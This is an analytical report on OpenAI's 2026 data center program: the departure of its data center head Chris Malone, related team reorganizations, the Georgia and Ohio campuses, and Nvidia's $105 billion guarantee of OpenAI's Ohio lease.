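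Malone's job was now narrower. He had gone from running a team to sharing one, with an additional manager above him. The work still mattered because the design group helped decide how large each cluster should be and where it should go. But those choices depended on what cloud companies would sell and when builders could finish, and two other groups now dealt with them. Saddock filled the vacancy Heyde had left, so his appointment reduced Malone's role less than it might seem.

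### When Malone stopped reporting to Brockman

Malone must have moved from Brockman to Katti between November 2025 and mid-March 2026, at least five months before he left in August. The Tom's Hardware article on Katti's remit, which was online by 12 March, said that the head of data centers reported to Katti. The Deep News account of 17 March places Malone's time under Brockman before Katti's appointment. Both contradict TechRadar, which cites The Wall Street Journal and implies that Malone changed managers only weeks before he left.

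TechRadar may have inferred the "weeks" itself. The Next Web's summary of the same Journal story mentions leadership changes in the infrastructure team but doesn't date them. Gardizy wrote both the March report and the Journal story, and is unlikely to have presented a change that had been public since the spring as new in August. TechRadar may have conflated that change with the appointment of a chief technology officer in July.

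Malone worked under Katti for at least five months, and perhaps nine, before he left, so the change of manager can't have been the whole explanation. It would be an obvious possible reason if he had stopped reporting directly to the president in July or August.

### Earlier exits from the same team

Heyde, who had led the search for sites in 2025, left shortly before the March reorganization. The Deep Dive says he vocally supported OpenAI building its own data centers and left quietly. OpenAI had turned to renting by then, but Heyde gave no public reason for leaving, so a link between the two is only a guess.

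Three more people followed within weeks. On 9 April The Information reported that Hoeschele had already left and that two colleagues, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan, had announced their departures. Hemani worked on business development and compute strategy, and Saharan helped lead the compute staff. All three had helped start Stargate. A day later Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that they were going to Meta.

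Hoeschele's exit came less than four weeks after the news that he would lead partnerships. The turn to renting explains his exit less well than Heyde's, because it had given Hoeschele's group, which managed the cloud contracts, more to do. All three went to Meta, which suggests that Meta had recruited them together, and people who can arrange gigawatts of compute were in demand at every large AI company. Meta builds its own data centers, which may also have appealed to people who had joined Stargate to do that.

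After April, Malone was the only one left of the three managers who had led OpenAI's site search and data center teams in 2025.

### The pause of Stargate UK

Also on 9 April, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a British project it had announced the previous September with Nvidia and the data center builder Nscale. The partners had meant to install up to 8,000 AI chips in the first quarter of 2026 and possibly 31,000 later, according to DIGIT.

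OpenAI cited regulation and the cost of energy as its reasons for pausing Stargate UK. City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it would go ahead once conditions allowed long-term investment. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* adds that the regulatory concern was mainly about copyright, and suggests that wider uncertainties may have driven the decision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) connects the pause with an effort to rein in spending before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

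A rough calculation gives an idea of how much the energy price could have mattered. OpenAI's 2025 figures for Stargate imply about 2.5 kilowatts per chip, so the first 8,000 would have needed some 20 megawatts:

8,000 chips × 2.5 kilowatts = 20 megawatts

20 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 175 million kilowatt-hours a year

If British electricity cost 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour than American electricity (an illustrative assumption), powering the project's 20 megawatts would cost an extra $17.5 million a year. At Stargate's average price, that capacity would cost about $1 billion, so the extra electricity would add less than 2 percent a year, or about 9 percent over five years. This is enough to make a company prefer another country, but it seems too little to stop a project it badly wanted.

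The pause barely affected OpenAI's total compute. Even with all 31,000 chips, Stargate UK would have drawn about 78 megawatts, less than 7 percent of what OpenAI had in Abilene. But the pause does show that the caution of early 2026 went beyond OpenAI's own building plans, since Nscale was supposed to provide the data centers in Britain.

### Who held the work by July

In July 2026 OpenAI made Uday Ruddarraju its chief technology officer for compute. He had joined from xAI a year earlier, and before xAI he had worked at eBay and the stock-trading company Robinhood. Kulkarni (2026), in *Uday Ruddaraju Appointed CTO, Compute At Microsoft-Backed OpenAI*, reported the appointment on 19 July and spelled his name differently.

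Ruddarraju announced his appointment on LinkedIn. Outlook Business' *Indian-Origin Tech Leader Uday Ruddaraju is New CTO, Compute at OpenAI* quotes his post, which lists the work ahead on servers, networks, storage and the software for training models, as well as "data centre builds spanning civil, mechanical, and electrical engineering". Malone, a mechanical engineer, had spent his career on such buildings. Ruddarraju, who studied computer science, was now responsible for them as part of a larger system.

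The Next Web and TechRadar both wrote after Malone's exit that OpenAI had not named its new CTO for computing capacity. TechRadar counts this person separately from Ruddarraju, whom it lists as leader of the data center team. The CTO is almost certainly Ruddarraju, since Oladimeji gives him that title from July and Ruddarraju's own announcement came more than a month before either article. Three people rather than four were therefore responsible for Malone's former work.

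The other two were Brent Mayo and Spas Lazarov. Mayo, who had also come from xAI, ran building and delivery. Lazarov, the former Apple director whom Brockman had hired by July 2025, led data center engineering. OpenAI has not published a date for either appointment, but TechRadar reported that the work was divided this way before Malone left. Katti still oversaw Stargate.

TechRadar and Oladimeji do not mention Caulfield or Saddock, so it is unclear whether Mayo and Lazarov replaced them or worked alongside them. Malone's remaining responsibilities are also unclear. If he still shared leadership of technical design in July, his job was very similar to Lazarov's.

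## Summer 2026: the sites under way and who pays for them

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had one large campus operating in Abilene, Texas, and several others that would not be ready for months or years. In July and August it announced its two biggest projects so far, a campus in Georgia that it would develop itself and one in southern Ohio that it would lease.

The table shows OpenAI's six main US sites at the end of August. A question mark means the entry is inferred from who builds the site or from the type of contract.

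| Site | Capacity | Owner | Who finances it | Designer | Arrangement | Promised date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Crusoe (?) | Crusoe's investors and lenders (?) | Crusoe and Oracle (?) | Rented cloud capacity | Already in use |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | SB Energy | SB Energy, with $500 million each from OpenAI and SoftBank | OpenAI | Lease of a whole facility | About March 2027 |
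| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Part of about 4.9 GW at three sites | Vantage (?) | Banks (?) | Vantage and Oracle (?) | Rented cloud capacity | About 2028 (?) |
| Michigan | Over 1 GW | A developer working with Oracle (?) | PIMCO, for about $10 billion of $16.3 billion | The developer and Oracle (?) | Rented cloud capacity (?) | — |
| Effingham County, Georgia | 3.2 GW from the grid | A public authority owns the land; buildings undecided | OpenAI, which is looking for partners | OpenAI | OpenAI develops the site; final form undecided | 2028 to 2032 |
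| Pike County, Ohio | About 8 GW for the computers | SB Energy | SoftBank, other investors and lenders, with a guarantee from Nvidia | OpenAI and Nvidia, with SB Energy (?) | Lease of a whole facility | 2028 to 2032 |

Some of these entries are rough. The 4.9 GW is OpenAI's combined figure for its three newer Oracle sites, minus the Abilene expansion it later dropped. The Milam County date is the end of the 18 months OpenAI gave in September 2025 for its SoftBank sites. The Wisconsin date is even rougher. It is based on Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025), which reported that the partners would invest over three years.

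In July, OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) described the Abilene site as "operating at scale" and training the company's most advanced models. The Georgia and Ohio sites have more planned capacity than the other four combined, but neither will supply any before 2028.

### Georgia and the question of ownership

OpenAI announced the Georgia campus, which it calls Project Camellia, on 22 July. The site covers 1,400 acres of an industrial park near Savannah, and Georgia Power is to deliver the 3.2 GW in phases. The Next Web's *OpenAI plans a $30bn Georgia data centre* reports that OpenAI committed to spend $20 billion in the county to qualify for a tax break, while Sachin Katti expected the full 3.2 GW to cost more than $30 billion.

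Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*, calls Georgia the first site that OpenAI designed and led itself. The claim about leading is better supported than the claim about design, because by OpenAI's own account the Milam County data center already used its design. In Georgia, OpenAI also ran the development for the first time, looking for the land, negotiating with the county and arranging the power. The Georgia design was unfinished. In late July the county manager, Tim Callanan, had seen only preliminary site plans, according to The Current GA's *As Effingham County data center plan advances* (2026).

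Brandt Herndon, who heads the county's development authority, said in the same article that OpenAI first contacted him about the project in the fall of 2025, when it was also negotiating with SoftBank over Milam County. OpenAI continued with the Georgia project after it turned to partners and rented servers in early 2026, so it had evidently not given up on developing data centers itself.

The land itself belongs to the Effingham County Industrial Development Authority, a public body that acquired it in 2006. According to the Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input*, the authority made Broe Real Estate Group and its partner OmniTRAX the exclusive developers of the industrial park in 2016. The first planning application for Project Camellia names another company, Octans GA LLC of Macon, as the developer. The newspaper doesn't say who is behind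 Octans, which may well be a company that OpenAI or a partner created just for this project.

The buildings did not exist yet, and OpenAI had not decided who would own them. OpenAI wrote that "significant work" remained on the financing and the operating model, and The Next Web reported that it was looking for partners to help pay for and build the campus. Still, the county treated OpenAI as the future taxpayer. The development authority halved OpenAI's property tax for 15 years and fixed the tax rate at the 2026 level. But if a partner finances the buildings and rents them to OpenAI, the arrangement in Georgia will closely resemble the one in Milam County.

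In August 2026, OpenAI controlled the project but did not own the land, and it might never own the buildings. It also carried more of the early risk than in its other deals, because it had promised to pay for all the electrical infrastructure the campus needs.

Katti said OpenAI would publish its blueprints for buildings, hardware and networks for others to use. This could help OpenAI even where it is only a tenant, because builders who know its designs should find it easier to bid for its projects.

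### Ohio: an 8 GW lease

Ownership is much clearer in Ohio. OpenAI (2026) announced on 17 August in *OpenAI joins PORTS-Pike project* that SoftBank's SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus, and that OpenAI will lease about 8 GW for 20 years. Axios reported a ten-year lease in *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026), but the companies themselves say 20. Part of the campus will stand on the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant. The campus's planned capacity is more than four times OpenAI's total compute in 2025.

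The first 800 megawatts can largely use the utility AEP's existing power lines. The other nine tenths need new power plants and transmission lines. SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build at least 10 GW of generation, which the joint press release equates to 8 GW for the computers (Nvidia, 2026). At least 9.2 GW of that generation will burn natural gas. Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026) traces $33.3 billion of the funding to Japan, under its trade agreement with the United States.

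These plants were at an early stage. According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, the developer was seeking approval for a first gas project of up to about 2 GW and hoped to start building it in early 2027. AEP also needed approval for a transmission line of roughly 50 miles. In July, Ohio's environmental agency found one of the project's water-quality applications incomplete and asked for more information. The 2028 date for the first 800 megawatts looks plausible, since it depends least on new plants. The 2032 date for the whole campus requires several large construction projects to finish at about the same time.

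OpenAI starts paying only when completed capacity becomes available, so SB Energy carries the direct cost of any delay. SB Energy also has to raise the money, and Rooprai and Bautzer report in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, citing unnamed sources, that the financing was still undefined in August. The company would first raise equity, possibly from a public share sale and from SoftBank, and then borrow through project loans and perhaps bonds.

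Lenders had been reluctant to rely on OpenAI's rent in 2025, and the company still had no investment-grade credit rating. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says that AI labs are growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit can support. Nvidia therefore agreed to guarantee part of what OpenAI will owe.

### How the guarantee works

The guarantee covers leases for 4.25 GW, a little over half the campus. The main terms come from Nvidia (2026), in its quarterly report for the period to 26 July, and from State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026), an analysis of an earlier filing. Put together, they work like this:

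1. SB Energy completes one of nine phases, and OpenAI's lease for that phase begins. Nvidia's guarantee for the phase generally takes effect only at this point. Nvidia expects the first in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028.
2. OpenAI pays its rent and power bills. As it does so, the amount that Nvidia stands behind falls over the 20 years.
3. If OpenAI misses lease payments, or becomes insolvent and defaults, Nvidia can take over the lease, help find a new tenant, arrange a sale or let the lease end. It can also delay the choice for up to a year while it covers certain costs.
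4. SB Energy collects what a new tenant or buyer pays. Nvidia covers the gap between that sum and a guaranteed minimum value.
5. OpenAI owes Nvidia whatever Nvidia has paid out.

In short:

Nvidia's payment = guaranteed minimum value − amount recovered from a new tenant or buyer

Nvidia will pay no more than $105 billion in total. Suppose OpenAI defaults when the open phases have a guaranteed minimum value of $60 billion. If a new tenant signs a lease worth $45 billion, Nvidia pays the $15 billion difference. If the site brings in only $10 billion, Nvidia pays $50 billion.

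The minimum value covers data center, power and transmission costs, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. It does not include the chips. State of AI points out that the August filing left out the minimum values, which makes it hard to estimate what a default would cost Nvidia. Nvidia will pay only after a default. It isn't lending or spending the money, although TechRadar describes the arrangement as "up to $105 billion in financing".

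The guarantee also ends if OpenAI achieves "a satisfactory credit rating". State of AI reasonably concludes that the guarantee substitutes for such a rating. SB Energy's lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit until OpenAI's own is good enough.

In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's chips, with limited exceptions. This is a concession by OpenAI, which also planned to use AMD's chips and its own. OpenAI's control of the design at Milam County left it free to do so there, but it is designing the Ohio campus with Nvidia, around Nvidia's platform.

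### Who loses if OpenAI can't pay

If OpenAI defaulted in 2027, the first lease would not have begun, so Nvidia would generally owe nothing and SB Energy would have an unfinished campus with no tenant. SB Energy's shareholders would lose first, mainly SoftBank but also OpenAI and Nvidia, which is putting $1.5 billion into the company. Lenders would lose next if the site was worth less than the loans. The guarantee therefore does little to reassure lenders during the riskiest years of construction, unless they trust OpenAI to last until the buildings open.

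Once several phases were open, Nvidia could bear most of the loss. OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia would be worth little, since OpenAI would owe the money only after failing to pay its rent. Lenders would be well protected up to the minimum value. SB Energy would still lose any rent above that value. It would also lose all the rent on the remaining 3.75 GW or so, unless Nvidia had used its option to guarantee that capacity too. Whoever had financed the chips would have to recover their money separately.

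Nvidia could probably afford to pay. It made $71.5 billion before tax in the quarter to July 2026, so the full $105 billion equals about one and a half quarters of profit at that level. But its profit might have fallen by the time it had to pay. State of AI argues that the site would be hardest to let when the guarantee is triggered, because OpenAI's failure would make investors and other AI companies more cautious. Nobody has had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of this size before.

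This objection is serious if the whole industry runs into trouble. It is weaker if OpenAI fails because its customers have moved to Anthropic or Google, since those companies would then need more compute and might want a finished campus with its own power. Nvidia similarly says that many kinds of customers could use the site, but a new tenant would still have to want Nvidia's chips and a location in rural Ohio.

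Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected criticism that the deal was "circular", meaning that a supplier pays its customer to buy its products. "OpenAI will pay the lease," he said. That is true as long as OpenAI stays solvent. But the guarantee helps SB Energy finance a building that OpenAI will fill with Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia's future sales and possible losses both depend on OpenAI.

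### From $250 billion to $105 billion

Several articles about Malone's departure appeared within days of the Ohio agreement and gave different figures for it. The Next Web's article said Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of $250 billion. That figure dates from July, when Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia was weighing such a guarantee and that its shares had fallen 4.5 percent that morning. On 14 August The Wall Street Journal reported that the companies had cut the figure to less than $120 billion in response to investors' concerns. The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* adds that Nvidia would at first support only half of the project. Three days later the companies announced the final figure.

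Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026) puts the size of the cut in its headline. Most of it came from covering fewer buildings. If the $250 billion was for the whole 8 GW, the two versions compare like this:

$250 billion ÷ 8 GW = about $31 billion per GW

$105 billion ÷ 4.25 GW = about $25 billion per GW

Nvidia's guarantee is 58 percent smaller in total than the one it first considered, and about a fifth smaller per gigawatt. Nvidia has the option to extend it to about another 3.8 GW. At the same rate, that would add about $94 billion and bring the total to almost $200 billion.

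A larger figure, $350 billion, concerns the chips that would go inside the Ohio buildings. State of AI cites reports of separate talks in July about financing them. The $350 billion is not included in the $250 billion or the $105 billion.

### What each gigawatt costs

Published prices for these projects run from about $9 billion to more than $60 billion per gigawatt. Most of the difference comes from the chips.

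| Project | Total | Capacity | Per GW | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, January 2025 | $500 billion | 10 GW | $50 billion | The whole program, very probably with chips |
| Stargate, September 2025 | Over $400 billion | Nearly 7 GW | About $57 billion | The same |
| Ohio, whole campus | At least $500 billion | 8 GW for the computers | At least $62.5 billion | Chips, power and construction |
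| Ohio, chips alone | $150 billion to $200 billion | 4.25 GW for the computers | $35 billion to $47 billion | One generation of Nvidia's systems |
| Michigan | $16.3 billion | Over 1 GW | Up to about $16 billion | The developer's financing, probably without chips |
| Georgia | Over $30 billion | 3.2 GW from the grid | About $9.4 billion | Land, buildings and electrical equipment (?) |

The total for Ohio comes from Network World (2026), which cites The Information and describes the campus as 10 GW. That works out to $50 billion per gigawatt, the same as for the original Stargate plan. The higher price per gigawatt is based on only the 8 GW that will reach the computers. The chip figures are Nvidia's own estimate of its revenue from each generation of hardware at the site.

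Nvidia's estimate also confirms that the $30 billion announced for the Georgia project doesn't include the chips. If about 2.7 of the project's 3.2 GW reaches the computers, one generation of Nvidia's systems for that capacity would cost roughly $95 billion to $127 billion, at least three times the announced price.

The Ohio and Georgia prices are actually compatible. At Nvidia's rates, chips for 8 GW would cost between $282 billion and $376 billion. The gas plants and transmission lines add about $37.5 billion. Subtracting both from $500 billion leaves $86 billion to $180 billion for everything else:

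$86 billion ÷ 8 GW = about $11 billion per GW

$180 billion ÷ 8 GW = about $23 billion per GW

The Georgia site costs about $11 billion per gigawatt that reaches the computers, which is the bottom of this range. The Michigan site also falls within the range if the $16.3 billion covers most of the construction. These are rough calculations based on early estimates, but they suggest that a data center without chips costs between $10 billion and $25 billion per gigawatt, and that the chips cost two to four times as much.

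The chips also wear out or become outdated long before the building does. Nvidia expects several generations of hardware at the Ohio site over 20 years. Three generations for the first 4.25 GW alone would cost $450 billion to $600 billion at today's estimate. OpenAI's total costs therefore depend more on how often it replaces the chips, and on what terms, than on whether it owns or leases its buildings.

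### The spending forecasts

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Osmonbekov. TechRadar, citing CNBC, puts the total to 2030 at roughly $600 billion, while other reports put it at $750 billion. The $600 billion figure has the clearer origin, since it matches what OpenAI had been telling investors by February. The $750 billion figure may reflect a later revision, because the company's forecasts were rising again by the summer.

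Starting from $50 billion in 2026 and assuming steady growth, the two totals imply quite different paths:

| Total, 2026 to 2030 | Growth needed each year | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | About 45 percent | About $221 billion |
| $750 billion | About 57 percent | About $304 billion |

OpenAI forecast revenue of a little over $280 billion for 2030. That would cover the year's compute on the $600 billion path, with some left for wages and other costs. On the $750 billion path, compute alone would cost more than the forecast revenue, so the company would have to earn more than it expected or keep raising money.

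Nvidia published a third number, valuing OpenAI's commitments, including a possible extension in Ohio, at roughly $600 billion of Nvidia hardware through 2030. This is Nvidia's potential revenue rather than OpenAI's budget. Cloud companies will buy some of the chips and charge OpenAI for them over several years, partly after 2030. Even so, hardware from one supplier would match the entire lower forecast, before OpenAI paid for buildings, power or AMD's chips. If OpenAI carries out most of what it has announced, it will probably spend more than $600 billion by 2030 or soon afterwards.

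Katti did not think OpenAI had ordered too much. "If anything, we should have bought a lot more," he told Time in August.

### Public opposition

In the same month, Sam Altman conceded to Time that "people hate data centers", at least for now. A Gallup poll released in May had found that seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their area, and 48 percent of all respondents were strongly opposed. Only 8 percent of the opponents lived near a data center, Osmonbekov notes, so the opposition does not come mainly from direct experience. The same discontent lay behind the 48 blocked or stalled projects and the August measures in Texas and Pennsylvania. The Texas review of grid connections could delay the Milam County site. Pennsylvania set new requirements on energy costs, the environment and local communities, but none of OpenAI's six main sites is there.

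OpenAI faced opposition in Georgia. About 1,000 people came to an open house on 23 July, the day after the announcement, and a petition against the project soon passed 10,000 signatures. Many residents objected most to the secrecy. The development authority had signed a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI and approved the tax break the evening before the announcement. The project needed no rezoning because the county had listed data centers as a permitted use of industrial land in 2025. OpenAI promised $80 million for the community, a cooling system that reuses its water, and lower power use when the grid is under strain. These promises did not satisfy Georgia senator Raphael Warnock, who visited the area and called for a moratorium on data centers, according to his office's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*. The county's commissioners nevertheless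 approved the site plan in November, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Approves OpenAI Site Plan, Tables Moratorium* (2026).

The Ohio campus looked easier. Rooprai and Bautzer's sources saw little risk that local opposition would delay it, because the state supported it and two federal departments were involved. Those sources were familiar with the financing talks and may have had an interest in sounding confident. But SB Energy, as the builder and owner, will have to obtain most of the permits, whereas in Georgia OpenAI has taken on much of that work.

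## August 2026: what was reported about Malone's exit

Chris Malone left OpenAI in the week of 17 August 2026, and the news came out on Tuesday 25 August. OpenAI confirmed that he had left and issued a short statement about its infrastructure staff. Most of the other details come from unnamed sources, and the explanations for his exit are journalists' inferences.

### The order of events

Anissa Gardizy broke the story in The Wall Street Journal. Gizmodo's *Head of Data Centers at OpenAI Reportedly Quits* describes her article as anonymously sourced and dates the exit only to "last week". InternetUA's Ukrainian report, *Триває хвиля звільнень в OpenAI* (2026), takes the same date from the Journal. OpenAI had announced its lease of about 8 GW in Ohio on the Monday of that week. Malone therefore left within days of the company's largest data center deal, though nobody has reported a connection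 between the two.

On the day the Journal published its story, an OpenAI spokesperson told Dina Bass of Bloomberg that Malone was no longer with the company, according to The Next Web. Malone did not reply to a LinkedIn message from Bloomberg. CNBC and TechCrunch obtained a statement from OpenAI. TechRadar's summary on 1 September gave neither a reason for his departure nor a new employer.

The Next Web puts the Journal's article and the confirmation on a Monday, which would be 24 August, but that is probably a day too early. InternetUA links to a TechCrunch article dated 25 August. *OpenAI data centres chief Chris Malone exits amid IPO push* (Holloway, 2026) was published at 20:53 GMT that Tuesday, late afternoon in New York. The Chinese financial news service Cailian Press followed about an hour and a half later with *OpenAI数据中心负责人离职 高管接连出走引发关注* (财联社, 2026). If the Journal had published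 on the 24th, other outlets would surely have picked up the story before the next afternoon. Gizmodo also mentions a Politico story "from Monday", which a journalist would hardly write on the Monday itself.

*在职约17个月：曝OpenAI数据中心负责人马隆已离职* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, dates CNBC's report to 26 August because the site was using Beijing time. In New York it was still the evening of the 25th.

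Several articles quote Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, playing down the number of executives who had left. 财联社 reports that he made those remarks the previous week, so he was not responding to the news about Malone.

It is also unclear whether Malone resigned. Gizmodo used "quits" in its headline, and Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Data Center Chief Departs Amid Latest Leadership Shake-Up* described him as stepping down. OpenAI confirmed only that he no longer worked there, which would be true whether he resigned, the company ended his job, or the two sides agreed to part.

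### OpenAI's statement and its two versions

OpenAI did not mention Malone in the statement. The company said it had reorganized its infrastructure staff to support the scale and pace of its work, and that it now had "a strong, deeply experienced data center team" with clear leadership and the technical expertise to carry out its plans. It was evidently more concerned with reassuring readers about the building program than with explaining why Malone had left.

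Reports differ on when the reorganization happened. Outlook Business, citing CNBC, quotes the statement as beginning "Earlier this year, we reorganized our infrastructure organization". Osmonbekov also cites CNBC but quotes "recently reorganized", and TechRadar quotes the same words from TechCrunch. Among the Chinese reports, 财联社 and IT之家 have "recently", while Jiemian News's *OpenAI数据中心项目高管克里斯·马龙已离职* (2026) has "earlier this year".

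Both versions are attributed to CNBC, so either OpenAI sent out a corrected statement or CNBC amended its article. The times of the Chinese reports don't show which version is older. 财联社 published "recently" at 6:27 a.m. Beijing time, 界面新闻 published "earlier this year" at 7:23, and IT之家 published "recently" at 8:37.

The wording affects how closely the reorganization and the exit seem to be linked. "Recently" suggests July, when Uday Ruddarraju became chief technology officer (CTO) for compute, about a month before Malone left. "Earlier this year" suggests the March reorganization under Sachin Katti, five months before Malone left. A manager who leaves a month after a reorganization may well be leaving because of it. After five months, a connection is less likely but still possible, since it can take that long to realize a new job is unsatisfying or to find another one.

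"Earlier this year" is the safer wording because it is true of both dates. "Recently" could also be accurate, because OpenAI has never published a full account of the changes it made in or before July. The company may have been describing a reorganization that took place in stages.

### What is confirmed and what is not

The table sorts the main claims by the evidence behind them.

| Claim | Evidence |
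|---|---|
| Malone no longer works at OpenAI | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| He left in the week before 25 August | Unnamed sources, in the Journal |
| OpenAI had reorganized its infrastructure staff | Confirmed by OpenAI, with two versions of the date |
| OpenAI has a CTO for compute | Public since July, when Ruddarraju announced it |
| OpenAI is reviving plans to lease entire facilities | Unnamed sources, in the Journal |
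| Other managers lead that effort | The Journal, probably from the same sources |
| Malone resigned | Inferred from the fact that he left |
| His exit had been coming for some time | Inferred by TechRadar from the division of his job |
| OpenAI is turning from building to leasing | Inferred by The Next Web and TechRadar |
| He may have left because his shares had vested | Suggested by The Next Web, without evidence about his shares |

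界面新闻 separates these categories more clearly than most of the longer articles. Its report, only a few sentences long, attributes the confirmation to OpenAI's spokesperson and the leasing plans to people familiar with the matter.

### His tenure and the "unnamed" CTO

Most outlets report that Malone spent 17 months at OpenAI, while Oladimeji gives 18 months and Outlook Business a year and a half. All three figures are compatible with a start in March 2025. Depending on the exact dates, he stayed between about 16 and a half months (31 March 2025 to 17 August 2026) and 17 months and three weeks (1 March 2025 to 21 August 2026). Counting both March and August as full months gives 18. Seventeen is the best round figure. He had held his last known role, joint head of technical design, for only about five months.

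A more misleading discrepancy is that The Next Web and TechRadar treated the new CTO as unnamed, although Ruddarraju's appointment had been public since July. The Next Web even listed the CTO's name as the first thing to watch for.

They may have been right in a narrow sense, because Ruddarraju made the announcement himself and OpenAI may never have issued a press release. But the supposed secrecy about the CTO's name in late August makes Ruddarraju sound like a hurried replacement for Malone, when he had taken the post a month before Malone left.

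### Was OpenAI turning from building to leasing?

The Journal reported that OpenAI was reviving some data center projects that would involve leasing entire facilities and, in a line Gizmodo quotes, that "other leaders are heading that effort." The Next Web and TechRadar took this as a sign that OpenAI was moving from construction to leasing. The Next Web argued that OpenAI was showing a preference for leasing by reviving it while its "head of construction" was leaving.

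This reading compares August 2026 with early 2025 and leaves out the time in between, when OpenAI set its own data centers aside and turned to the cloud companies. By August, OpenAI had little data center construction of its own left to abandon.

The word "leasing" adds to the confusion because it covers two arrangements. In April, gmt8press' *OpenAI executive Peter Hoeschele leaves the company* (2026) described the turn to cloud servers as "leasing compute resources", whereas the Journal was writing about leasing whole buildings. Using the same word for both hides the change and makes it look as if OpenAI had kept to one policy since it stopped building.

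By the time Malone left, Brent Mayo was running building and delivery, so Malone was also not head of construction, and may never have been. His exit is therefore poor evidence of OpenAI's view of construction.

TechRadar's version is more cautious. It contrasts leasing with OpenAI's *initial* plans and adds that the company had seemed less interested in building lately. This is fair as a comparison with the beginning of 2025. Crowdfund Insider reports that Malone's departure coincided with a shift towards cloud providers, but that shift had begun at least five months earlier.

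The Journal's word "reviving" fits better with a partial return to the earlier plans, because OpenAI had set aside its own data center program, or at least given it a lower priority. Leasing whole facilities would bring back a good part of that program, much as the Milam County agreement had done in January.

#### Ohio

The Ohio agreement supports this interpretation, because OpenAI will lease the whole campus and is taking part in the design. Compared with the earlier sites, the change is large. The two Oracle sites in Abilene and Michigan and the three newer Oracle sites come to about 7.1 GW of capacity that OpenAI rents or probably rents as a cloud customer. Before August it had one whole-facility lease, for 1.2 GW in Milam County. Leaving Georgia aside, the share of leased facilities at OpenAI's main US sites changed like this:

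Before Ohio: 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 7.1) = 14 percent

After Ohio: 9.2 ÷ (9.2 + 7.1) = 56 percent

These are planned capacities, which the companies don't all measure in the same way, and the Ohio campus will not be complete before 2032. The calculation also omits cloud capacity from Microsoft, Amazon and others. Still, one contract increased whole-facility leases from a small part of the program to more than half.

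However, the agreement limits OpenAI's control by largely tying the campus to Nvidia's chips. A cloud customer might have less say over the cooling but could split its orders among several kinds of chips.

The Journal's report may not refer to Ohio. The Next Web describes projects that "would involve" leasing, which sounds like deals still under negotiation, but the companies had announced the Ohio lease eight days before the article appeared. Gardizy's sources may have meant further campuses.

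#### Georgia

One such project could be the 3.2 GW campus in Georgia, which OpenAI is developing itself. It is the strongest evidence against a simple switch from building to leasing. If the company had wanted to leave construction to others, it would hardly have taken on the land, permits and electrical infrastructure for the site.

But if OpenAI finds a partner to finance and own the buildings, the Georgia project will count as a lease too. OpenAI would then be using a lease to finance its own project, whereas The Next Web describes leasing finished capacity that someone else has already connected to the grid.

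Such projects became possible again because Nvidia's guarantee gave the lenders in Ohio another company to rely on. OpenAI also needed the capacity. 财联社 reports that OpenAI had raised its planned compute spending through 2030 from about $600 billion to about $750 billion, which is also why articles about Malone give different totals.

The evidence therefore suggests that OpenAI was taking back some control of its data centers rather than retreating again from building them. The change was limited, since OpenAI kept its cloud contracts and would not own the Ohio campus. It should still have given Malone more of the work he knew, because a tenant that specifies its own cooling and power systems needs experienced data center engineers, and he had been designing such systems for most of his career. The Journal's report that others were leading the effort is more relevant to his exit than the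 choice between leasing and building.

### Why he may have left

Neither Malone nor OpenAI has said why he left, and nobody else has established the reason. The Next Web points out that companies rarely explain departures at this level, so the lack of an explanation is not evidence of a conflict. The explanations below differ mainly in how well they fit the dates.

The explanation with the most evidence is that Malone's job had shrunk. OpenAI narrowed his role in March and had given more of his work to other managers by the time he left. When it revived its leasing plans, it put other people in charge of them. TechRadar concludes that his exit had been likely for some time.

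Malone's plan to leave may instead have caused the handover of his work. If he had told OpenAI in June that he wanted to leave, the company would have had good reason to give his work to Ruddarraju, Mayo and Lazarov before he went. The Journal's phrase about other leaders, as Gizmodo quotes it, doesn't settle this either, because it describes who was in charge in late August, after Malone had gone. The Next Web writes that others were leading the effort "in Malone's place", which implies that he would otherwise have led it, but that wording may be the outlet's own interpretation.

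The March reorganization is harder to explain as preparation for Malone's exit, since OpenAI gave him a new position in it and he stayed for another five months. He may still have been dissatisfied, but whatever made him leave in August probably happened after March.

Malone joined OpenAI when it hoped to build its own data centers, and several of his colleagues left after it turned away from that plan. In April, Gardizy's *OpenAI Stargate Leaders Depart in Latest Shakeup to Data Center Strategy* linked three of those exits to the data center strategy, at least in its headline.

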